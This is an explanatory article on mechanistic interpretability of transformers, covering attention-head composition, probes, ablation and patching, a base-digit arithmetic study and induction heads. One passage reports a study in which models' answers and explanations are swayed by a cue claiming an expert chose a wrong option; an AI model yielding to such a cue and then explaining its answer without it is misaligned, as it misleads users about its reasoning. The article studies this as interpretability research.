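# From what a layer encodes to how attention heads use it: query-key composition as evidence for an algorithm

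## What does it mean to say that a model encodes something, and that it runs an algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. Most recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. Researchers make two kinds of claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a model encodes some quantity, meaning that its internal activity contains a pattern that reveals, for instance, how many characters the current line of text has. The other is that the model runs an algorithm, meaning that it reaches its answer through particular steps in a particular order, with later steps using the results of earlier ones.

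To go from claiming that a model encodes something to claiming that it runs an algorithm, a researcher has to show that a later part of the network uses what an earlier part stored. One way this can happen is through query-key composition, in which one attention head writes something that changes where a later head attends.

Line breaking is a simple example. Much text wraps at a fixed width, and a language model that continues such text has to produce a newline at the right moment, although its input is only a sequence of integers, with no visual layout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, does this. Its results support, in slightly simplified form, a claim about encoding, "layer 2 encodes how many characters the line has", and a claim about an algorithm, "a later head compares that count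 with the line width, and the result determines the line break". Understanding how much these claims differ requires knowing what a layer and a head do.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The layers then run in order. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, give the prediction.

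Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. At any point it is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have added so far, so what layer 2 adds is still there at layer 10 unless some layer in between cancels it. A head can therefore use the output of another head many layers below. It can also ignore that output completely, because each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap. ("Reading" from the stream is the field's word for multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" for adding a vector to it.)

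Attention heads move information between positions. Let x_q be the residual-stream vector, as a column, at the position that attends, and x_k the vector at a position it can attend to. The matrix W_Q turns x_q into a query and the matrix W_K turns x_k into a key, both of length d_head. Their dot product, divided by the square root of d_head, is the attention score. Query and key meet only in this product, so one can merge the two matrices into a single one, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K:

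```
score(q, k) = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) / sqrt(d_head)
            = x_q^T W_QK x_k / sqrt(d_head)
```

Elhage and colleagues leave out the division, which shrinks all scores alike and does not change which key scores highest. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

```
A(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / [sum over j ≤ q of exp(score(q, j))]
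```

The sum stops at q because these models cannot attend to later positions in the text. Suppose a token can attend to only two positions, the last newline and some ordinary word. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 6 and 0 give 0.998 and 0.002. A moderate change in score can therefore move nearly all of a head's attention from one position to another.

Two further matrices determine what the head brings back. W_V extracts a value from x_k, W_O maps it into the residual stream, and their product is W_OV = W_O W_V. The head adds this vector at position q:

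```
output(q) = sum over k ≤ q of A(q, k) W_OV x_k
```

W_QK thus determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that the two can be studied separately, because positions that attend equally strongly to the same source receive the same contribution from it. The formulas above omit bias terms and positional encoding, and x in them is the vector after layer normalisation, which rescales it before each head reads it.

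All heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and maps the result back to the original length. If the width of the previous line is stored at one token and the count for the current line at another, an MLP can't combine them until a head has moved one of them.

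### Looking for a quantity, and interfering with it

Individual neurons are a poor unit of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to stand for one property. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept a person can understand. A common way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Someone then has to read the texts on which a direction is active and label it, for example "the line has 35 to 55 characters so far". The label is an interpretation, and some directions are hard to label at all.

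To use a probe, a researcher first chooses a quantity, such as the character count. She collects activations from many texts, records the true count for each, and trains a simple model, often a linear regression, to predict the count from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the quantity is decodable at the layer and position the activations came from. The probe is not part of the language model, so its success does not show whether anything inside the model uses the activations in a similar way.

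Probes and sparse autoencoders only observe a model's activations, while ablation and patching interfere with its computation. To ablate a head, a direction or a single connection, a researcher removes it, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. To patch, she replaces an activation with the one from another input. For example, she might store the activations that seem to hold the character count from a 30-character line, insert them while the model processes a 48-character line, and check whether the model continues the line where it would otherwise have broken it.

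Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed* that ablating a route can put the network into an unnatural state, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving unusual input. Patching, by contrast, leaves the rest of the computation as it was. Even when ablation avoids this problem, it reveals little about function. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) explains that ablation identifies heads whose removal harms a behaviour but doesn't show why those heads matter.

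### Two claims about one line of text

"Layer 2 encodes how many characters the line has" is a representational claim, meaning a claim that a quantity can be found in the model's activations at a given layer and position. Mechanistic Validity's *Representational Mode*, part of an online framework for evaluating claims about the inner workings of neural networks, requires such a claim to specify the content, its format and its location. Here the content is the character count. The format might be a single direction along which the activation vector moves as the line grows, or a curve in a subspace of a few dimensions. The location is the residual stream after layer 2, at the current token. The claim does not cover what the model does with the count.

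The claim that a model encodes a count can mean only that the count is decodable, or it can mean that the count is also causal, so that changing it changes where the model breaks the line. The causal version establishes more than a probe score does, but it doesn't identify the computation that leads from the count to the line break. If a researcher raises the encoded count and the newline comes earlier, an attention head may have compared the count with the line width, an MLP may have made that comparison, or the count may have contributed to a cruder signal that the line is getting long.

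"A later head compares that count with the line width, and the result decides the line break" is an algorithmic claim. It says that the model gets its answer by particular steps, in a particular order, each using the result of earlier ones. (The simplification lies in the singular "head" and in the word "decides": Gurnee and colleagues found several heads on each side, and the break also depends on the length of the next word.) Compared with the representational claim it adds five things:

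- a writer, that is, the head or heads whose output puts the count into the residual stream;
- a reader, the later head that takes this output in;
- the content passed between them, since the writer's output may carry other things besides the count, such as the number of tokens on the line, and the reader might respond to one of those;
- an order, in which the count comes first and the comparison uses it;
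- a rule, here that the head attends to the last newline when the count falls just short of the width.

Every transformer runs its layers one after another, so a list of active heads sorted by layer always looks like a sequence of steps, whether or not the later heads use the earlier ones' results. Mechanistic Validity's *Algorithmic Mode* identifies this as the typical failure of algorithmic claims and calls for identifying what operation each part performs on its input and where its output goes. Evidence of order must therefore show that one step's result is an input to another, and not the reverse or a parallel product. Suppose the head in question recomputed the line length from the token lengths. The count in layer 2 would be earlier, correct and perfectly decodable, but it would be a parallel product because the comparison would not depend on it.

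The rule needs separate evidence, because different rules can give the same answers. A model might subtract the count from the width, or it might break after nine tokens because the previous lines had about nine each. The two rules mostly agree on ordinary prose, but they give different answers on a line full of very long words, where nine tokens overrun the margin. Procedure evidence is evidence that the heads follow one particular rule rather than another that gives the same answers, so high accuracy on typical text is not enough.

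Mechanistic Validity also requires sufficiency, meaning that the claimed procedure should reproduce the behaviour when the researcher ablates the rest of the model. The comparison of count and width would fail this demanding standard on its own, because the model also needs the parts that predict the next word before it can tell whether that word fits. An algorithmic claim about one step can still be true and well supported without explaining the whole behaviour, provided that its author words it as a claim about that step.

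### Marr's levels and the call for algorithms

The vocabulary of algorithms comes partly from cognitive science. In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, such as producing a newline when the next word would cross the margin. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that produce or approximate this solution, such as a running count and a comparison. The implementation level describes the physical parts that realise them, which in a transformer are heads, neurons and weights.

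Marr's middle level includes both representations and processes, so the distinction between representational and algorithmic claims falls within that level. Mechanistic Validity traces this distinction to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that describing what a system represents does not yet describe how the system processes it.

Papers differ somewhat on where interpretability belongs on Marr's scale. *Understanding Large Language Models* places the analysis of circuits (groups of connected parts that produce a behaviour) at the algorithmic level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) locates the strength of mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level. Ku and colleagues also list patching and sparse autoencoders there, though they grant that neural networks blur the boundary. The label matters little, since patching can support "this head matters" or "this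 head receives the count from that one", depending on what the researcher patches and measures.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that too few studies examine language models at the algorithmic level. They define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs, and they want researchers to write down candidate algorithms before looking inside the model. In their case study, they gave Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, a description of connected rooms and asked whether a given path led to the goal. The candidates were two textbook search procedures: breadth-first search, which visits all rooms at one distance before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. They treated the pair of rooms with the most similar internal representations at each layer as that layer's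 step. On average, only 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first sequence in order, and only 24% matched a depth-first one.

This is evidence against the model performing either search at one step per layer. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because a layer doesn't have to correspond to a step and similarity doesn't have to mark the room being examined. Still, the hypothesis was specific enough to fail a test, unlike the bare claim that the model encodes the map.

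The opposite mistake is to claim an algorithm too early. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pattern in which researchers run ablations, analyse weights, and then announce that they have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. In its example, the strong wording did little harm because several groups had replicated the findings, different methods led to the same conclusion, and the task was a tightly constrained piece of mathematics. Few behaviours of a large language model have this much support. For the rest, the writer, reader, content, order and rule each need separate evidence.

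Query-key composition is a natural place to look for that evidence because it lets stored content determine where information moves. In the line-break case, the count enters the query at the current token and the width enters the key at the last newline, so a single attention score can reflect how they compare. An algorithm's steps can also run through other channels. In V-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's values, which changes what the later head passes on but not its attention weights. An MLP can combine any quantities that have already reached the same position. A search limited to queries and keys may therefore find no component that reads a quantity, even though the model uses it.

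## Why does finding a variable in a layer not show that the model uses it?

A successful probe does not show whether later layers depend on the quantity it recovers. We can rarely test this cleanly on ordinary language, because nobody can write down the intermediate steps a model should take to arrive at the next word. We can write down such steps for arithmetic. In May 2026, Darade and Thorat trained small transformers on a task whose solution has obvious intermediate steps and tested whether the output depended on those steps.

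### The base-digit study

The task is to find one digit of a number written in some base. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0, and has to output the digit at that position:

```
y = floor(N / B^D) mod B
```

For N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, the answer is the tens digit. The formula computes B^D = 10, divides N by it to get 34.5, rounds down to 34, and takes the remainder on dividing by 10, which is 4. A transformer that worked this way would have to store the power and then the quotient before it produced the answer.

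Darade and Thorat trained a 10-layer transformer from scratch three times, with a different random seed each time, on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They tested each network on pairs of number and base that it had not seen. One network reached 99.50% accuracy and the other two reached 100%, for an average of 99.83%. The networks had learned a reliable method, but not necessarily the formula's.

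D comes last in the test prompts, after N and B, so attention can bring information about both to the D token. Linear probes on that token's residual stream recovered B^D after layer 0, the first layer, with an R² of 1.00 (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). After layer 2, they recovered the quotient, both before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96. The answer was easiest to decode after layer 9, the last layer, at the position that produces the second answer digit, with an R² of 0.94. Probe accuracy therefore peaked first for the power, then for the quotient and last for the answer, which is the order of the formula.

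A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so the networks do make these quantities easier to recover than the input does. But much of this advantage existed before training, since probes on the same networks with their initial random weights also decoded the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well. To measure what training added, Darade and Thorat calculated how much of the gap between the untrained R² and 1 it closed. Training closed 98% of the gap for B^D at the D token after layer 0, but at most 32.8% for the quotients.

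An untrained network can score this well because its 384 activations per position still contain many nonlinear combinations of N, B and D that a regression can use. The probes also covered at most ten bases, and the same bases appeared in the fitting and test examples.

To see what the answer depends on, Darade and Thorat blocked only the attention from the two output positions to the D token. They extended this blocking layer by layer, once from the bottom up and once from the top down.

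| Layers with the block | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| none | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| all | 32.06% |

The output positions mostly don't need to attend to the D token from layer 2 upwards, provided they can attend to it at layer 1. Attention at layer 1 reads layer 0's output at that token, before the quotients reach their best probe score. This evidence is only suggestive, because probes could already decode the quotients well at that point, and the power perfectly.

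Patching gave clearer evidence. Darade and Thorat ran the model on a source prompt, but whenever an output position attended to the D token, they replaced that token's keys and values with those from a donor prompt. When the donor differed only in D, swapping at layer 1 alone changed 67.63% of the answers to the donor's answer. They then swapped at every layer. Each source now had three donors, and each donor changed a single input (the number, the base or the digit position) in a way that also changed the correct answer. Swapping from the donor that differed in D produced that donor's answer in 99.84% of cases, while swapping from the other two never changed the answer.

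Suppose the source is again N = 345, B = 10, D = 1, and the donor has N = 365. The donor's quotient is 36.5 and its answer is 6. If the output positions took the quotient from the D token, the patch should push the answer from 4 towards 6. Likewise, a donor with a different base would supply a different power. Neither kind of donor had any effect, so the output positions take D from this token, but not the power or the quotient.

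That rules out the staged algorithm for the route from the D token to the output, though the model may still divide somewhere else. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that would be enough for the task. Networks restricted to about 20% of the candidate connections still answered 93.40% of the test items, and in these reduced networks N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. The output positions then combine them in a computation that the study does not analyze, which could well include a quotient. The patch replaced keys and values together, so the study also does not establish whether D changes how strongly the output positions attend to the D token or only what they retrieve from it, a difference that is essential to a claim about query-key composition.

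Darade and Thorat suggest a plausible reason why a network might hold a quotient at a position where it isn't needed. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations needed at the output positions may also run at the D token and leave related quantities there as a by-product.

### What a high probe score can mean

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) lists several earlier critiques of probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued for comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task of matched complexity. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showed that a property can be decodable without mattering for the task. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a property, rather than just decoding it, and observed the model's behaviour.

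Several controls have since become common, and each tests for a different misleading cause of a high probe score. One such cause is that the probe has learned the task by itself. To check this, a researcher refits the probe with shuffled training labels. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers to follow a chain of links, probes with shuffled labels never exceeded an accuracy of 0.19, where chance was about 0.06. Testing on new examples matters for the same reason. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them had only memorised it.

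A probe may also pick up something trivial in the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore includes a classifier that uses only short letter sequences, not the model's activations. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence about the model.

The remaining control is to probe an untrained network, and results differ widely. In *Inside the Loop*, probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the signal came from training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that generates candidate molecules and found that probes predicted drug-likeness almost as well before training (a score of 0.581) as after it (0.586). Probes for numbers in language models seem especially prone to succeeding without training. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes for numeric comparisons already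 reach 0.86 to 0.89 at initialisation, probably because they learn a value for each number from the identity of its token. Anyone who finds a character count in a layer should therefore run the same probe on a model with random weights.

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates this with refusals. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Even if changing the activations leads to more refusals, this does not identify the model's own refusal mechanism.

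Experiments have found information that probes can decode but that appears to have little effect on a model's behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that solves Sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes decoded many task variables from the model, but ablating the directions they found had weak effects or effects similar to those of random controls. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks sparse-autoencoder features by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Many features with large probe weights appeared to have little influence on behaviour, though a smaller group consistently affected both the probe and behaviour.

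### Present, attributed, perturbable, causally used

Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four properties that could be confused: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A variable is present if one can decode it. It is attributed if ablation or patching traces an effect to a few components, and perturbable if an intervention at the relevant site moves the output. It is causally used only if replacing one of its values with another moves the output towards what the new value would produce, and does so by more than a matched intervention that carries no information about the variable.

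In the test case, a language model answers a multiple-choice question and then explains its answer. The question comes with a sentence claiming that a domain expert chose a particular wrong option. In three small open-weight models, this cue made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. Eftekharizadeh looks for several kinds of evidence, each with its own control, that the computation behind the explanation still depends on which option the cue named.

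Attribution may pick out a few components that matter for producing any fluent text. The control compares them with other components of the same kind, from the same layers and of similar general importance. In the experiment, which matched layer and kind, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones on one set of items but 1.85 times on another, below the required factor of 2.

Patching in any foreign activation might disturb the output, whatever that activation encodes. A second donor with a different cue controls for this. Activations from the original cue moved the explanation measure by 0.194, and those from the other cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect was specific to the original cue. The three donors in the base-digit study provide the same control, since a general disturbance from foreign activations would also have appeared with the N and B donors.

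Erasing a decodable direction may change the output only because any direction fitted to these activations would do so. The control is a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue was decodable with an R² of about 0.95, and erasing its direction had a clear but small effect, 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue. This was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with the typical geometry of the activations. But the direction from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of it was not specific to the cue, which the random direction alone would not have shown.

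A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the criterion on one of the two interventions, but this result is hard to interpret because the edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh found afterwards that the cue direction had changed the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as the random one. Directions of equal length can produce very unequal edits because the size of each edit depends on how much of the activation lies along that direction.

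A failed control is limited evidence too. It means only that one intervention at one place did not establish that the model uses the variable. The model may still use it through another subspace or in a nonlinear form.

### A patch that works through an unused direction

Patching can fail as evidence even when its effect is large and in the predicted direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model has three activations, h_1, h_2 and h_3, and its output is g = h_2 + h_3. On input A the activations are h_A = (2, 0, 1), and on input B they are h_B = (0, 0, 0), so g is 1 for A and 0 for B. h_1 differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. h_2 can change the output but is 0 for both inputs, so the difference in g comes entirely from h_3.

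Now patch from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/sqrt(2), which means replacing the part of h_B that lies along v with the corresponding part of h_A:

```
v^T (h_A - h_B) = 2/sqrt(2) = sqrt(2)
h_B' = h_B + sqrt(2) v = (1, 1, 0)
g(h_B') = 1 + 0 = 1
```

The output rises from 0 to 1, as if the model had received input A, while h_3 is still 0. The patch takes the difference in h_1 and writes half of it into h_2, a route that the model never uses on these inputs. Patching h_1 or h_2 separately reveals the problem, because neither patch changes g.

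The example follows an argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), who found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model should name the other as the recipient. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal in their queries. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little, since patching its whole hidden activation increased the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 8% instead of reducing it. But patching a single direction, trained to change the answer, within that activation cut the lead by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream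 only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects faithful directions. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the activations are (x, 0, x), the output is 2h_2 + h_3, and h_3 is plainly the faithful direction. If we remove the part of h_3's direction that the output ignores, patching along the remainder transfers only 20% of the effect, but only because the remainder is shorter than the original direction. Once it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it transfers the whole effect. The same is true of the remainder of the misleading direction, because a network with a single output is sensitive to only one direction. In this toy case, then, the test can't distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one after rescaling.

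Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak, since the learned direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the lead deserves attention. The two groups disagree more deeply about whether a route that opens only under intervention counts as part of the model's structure. Wu and colleagues regard such a route as a fact about distributed representations. But an algorithmic claim concerns what the model does on ordinary inputs, so the route has to operate without the patch.

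*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives another check, which doesn't require separating ignored from effective parts. It compares the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. If h_A in the example above is changed to (4, 0, 1), patching along v gives (2, 2, 0) and g = 2, copying everything else gives (2, -2, 1) and g = -1, and copying the whole state gives g = 1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained to produce the other input's answer moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match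 the whole-state effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The comparison doesn't catch every case, since with the original h_A the misleading direction and the whole state both give g = 1.

The base-digit result avoids this difficulty because Darade and Thorat copied the D token's complete keys and values from another prompt instead of learning a direction.

### Why researchers still need probes

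Darade and Thorat advise against abandoning probes. The formula and the probes gave them a candidate for their causal test by showing which quantities were decodable, at which token and after which layers. Without that, they would have had no particular reason to ask whether the D token passes on a quotient, or to build donors that differ in N and B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes newer work in which researchers find a direction with a probe and then intervene on it.

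In the line-break example, a probe can suggest that the current token holds the character count and the last newline holds the line width. A researcher can then choose donor lines that differ in only one of these, and patch the queries at the current token separately from the keys at the newline. If a donor with a different count changes where the head attends, but one with the same count and different words does not, that is much stronger evidence than the probe alone that the head uses the count.

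## How does one attention head change where a later head attends?

A stored character count can change where a head attends only if it changes that head's attention scores. An earlier head can change these scores by adding its output to the residual stream at the attending position, the position attended to, or both.

### The four terms of an attention score

At every position, the vector that reaches the later head (the reader) is the sum of the earlier head's (the writer's) output, w, and everything else in the stream, d. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, d is just the original token vector, so we call it the direct part.

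```
x_q = d_q + w_q
x_k = d_k + w_k
```

Inserting both sums in the score and multiplying out gives four terms. (To keep the formulas short, let W_QK absorb the division by sqrt(d_head).)

```
x_q^T W_QK x_k = d_q^T W_QK d_k     direct-direct
               + d_q^T W_QK w_k     K-composition
               + w_q^T W_QK d_k     Q-composition
               + w_q^T W_QK w_k     both at once
```

The direct-direct term compares the two positions without the earlier head's output. The K-composition term uses that output in the key, and the Q-composition term uses it in the query. The last term uses the earlier head's output at both positions.

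The writer's output at position k is itself a weighted sum over the positions to which the writer attended. Let A_w be the writer's attention weights, W_OV its OV matrix, and y_j the vector that it read at position j. The K-composition term then becomes

```
d_q^T W_QK w_k = sum over j ≤ k of A_w(k, j) d_q^T (W_QK W_OV) y_j
```

The product W_QK W_OV compares the reader's query at q with what the writer read at j, so the reader can attend to k because of a token at a third position, j. A head in the first layer can't do this, because its score depends only on the tokens at q and k and their positions. For Q-composition the product is W_OV^T W_QK, and for the term with both kinds of composition it is W_OV^T W_QK W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The model does not store them, but the two heads interact as if such a matrix connected them. The size of the product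 relative to its factors is also a rough score for how strongly two heads compose.

When several earlier components contribute, each side of the score splits into more parts, and there is one term for every pairing of a part from one side with a part from the other. In the line-break example, the term of interest pairs the output of the heads that write the count with that of the heads that write the width.

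A large term in the attention scores may not change the attention weights, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 7, 3, 3 and 3. A writer that added the same vector to every key would not affect the reader's attention, however long the vector was. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) therefore measure a component's influence on a head by how much its contribution to the scores varies across the positions the head can attend to.

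V-composition leaves the reader's attention weights alone. Let A_r be these weights and W_OV' the reader's own OV matrix. The part of the reader's output that comes from the writer is

```
sum over k ≤ q of A_r(q, k) W_OV' w_k
  = sum over k, j of A_r(q, k) A_w(k, j) (W_OV' W_OV) y_j
```

Elhage and colleagues call the result of V-composition a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is W_OV' W_OV. Two previous-token heads in a row, for instance, carry information from two tokens back. If a researcher records all attention patterns and holds them fixed, only V-composition can still respond to a change in the earlier head's output, because Q- and K-composition act by changing the patterns.

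### An induction head in numbers

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. In the sequence A B C A, the head therefore has to attend from the second A to B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that these two tokens initially have no information in common, so the head can't find B by comparing them directly.

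A previous-token head in an earlier layer provides the link. At each position it attends one step back and writes a tag for the token it finds there. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives the tag explicitly as W_O W_V applied to the embedding of the previous token. Suppose the tokens have the vectors e_A, e_B and e_C, their tags are t_A, t_B and t_C, and all six vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Suppose also that the reader's matrix turns each tag into four times the vector of its token, so that W_QK t_A = 4 e_A, and turns the token vectors themselves into zero. The query at the second A then gives these scores:

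| Position | Token | Vector that reaches the reader | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | e_A | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | e_B + t_A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | e_C + t_B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | e_A + t_C | 0 | 0.017 |

```
attention on B = e^4 / (e^4 + 3) = 54.6 / 57.6 ≈ 0.95
```

Without the tags all four scores are 0, and B gets an attention weight of 0.25, like every other position. The whole score of 4 comes from the K-composition term, in which d_q is e_A and w_k is t_A. The tag t_C is also present in the query, but this W_QK does not use tags there. Once the reader attends to B, its OV matrix copies B, which raises B's logit. (The first A has no predecessor, so the example leaves it untagged.)

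In this example, W_QK W_OV multiplies every token vector by 4, so it matches each token with itself. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same property in a trained two-layer model without MLPs. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning it stretches certain combinations of tokens without reversing their sign. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers had chosen these heads partly because they composed strongly with a previous-token head, but strong composition alone gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition in GPT-2, a larger model, between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

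Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested how much of a real head's behaviour this simple explanation covers, using a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. They kept the original text on the routes the explanation relies on and fed an unrelated text into all other routes through the induction heads. Then they measured how far the model's loss on each token moved from its original value. The explanation scored 28.2%, on a scale where 100% means the loss didn't change and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the two induction heads don't matter.

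Three additions raised this figure. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads also read. Including these and similar local routes gave 48.6%. Such a copy in the query is algebraically Q-composition, even though it carries no information from other positions, so a large Q-composition term doesn't by itself show that a head has received anything new. Matching up to three recent tokens instead of one gave 55.2%. Finally, one induction head also seemed to attend to tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. This requires the token itself in the key, and including it gave 73.5%.

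These percentages cover all tokens in ordinary web text, not only repeated passages, so 28.2% does not measure how well the simple story explains repetition. But it does show that the two heads do more than that story describes.

Matching several tokens uses the term in which earlier heads contribute to both the query and the key. If the text contains A1 A2 B and later A1 A2, the later head can compare a tag for A1 in the query with a tag for A1 in the key. Elhage and colleagues mention that some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back, presumably for this purpose.

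The clearest measurement of this term comes from masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and can use the context on both sides. Every masked position starts with the same mask vector, so that vector can't indicate which earlier passage to look for. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of this kind and expanded the scores of their induction heads into terms. Some first-layer heads write each position's left neighbour, and others write its right neighbour. The induction heads then match the neighbour of the masked token with the same neighbour in the earlier passage. In six models, the term in which the same first-layer head supplied both the query and the key contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

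Catruna and Radoi also removed these writer heads. They gave the models two passages that supported different answers, one matching only on the left and the other only on the right. The models initially rated the two answers about equally. Removing the left-neighbour head shifted them towards the answer supported by the right neighbour, and removing the right-neighbour head had the opposite effect. This shows that the heads identified by the expansion influence the models' answers.

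### The same behaviour through the query

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes an induction head that uses Q-composition instead of K-composition. The writer is a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. In A B C A, the writer at the second A attends to the first A and writes "position 1" into the stream. The reader's query then matches the next position, position 2, where B is.

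The writer's output is u_1, and the position vector at B is p_2. If u_1^T W_QK p_2 = 4 and the other scores are 0, B again gets an attention weight of 0.95, but the score now comes from the Q-composition term.

If the position vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, moving one position forward is the same rotation at every position, so a single matrix can do it, and W_QK can include that rotation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports evidence of such a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream.

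The two mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and the same prediction, so distinguishing them requires intervening on the query and key separately. Suppose we run the model on A B C A but take the reader's query at the last position from the donor sequence B A C A. Under K-composition, the query still matches a token whose predecessor is A, so the reader should still attend to B. Under Q-composition, the donor's query contains "position 2", where the earlier A is in the donor sequence, so the reader should move to position 3 and attend to C. This is a stronger test than removing the writer, because each mechanism implies a particular position rather than just a drop in performance.

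Ablation can also separate the routes if it removes only one at a time. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) separately ablates the first layer's contributions to the second layer's queries, keys and values in a two-layer model.

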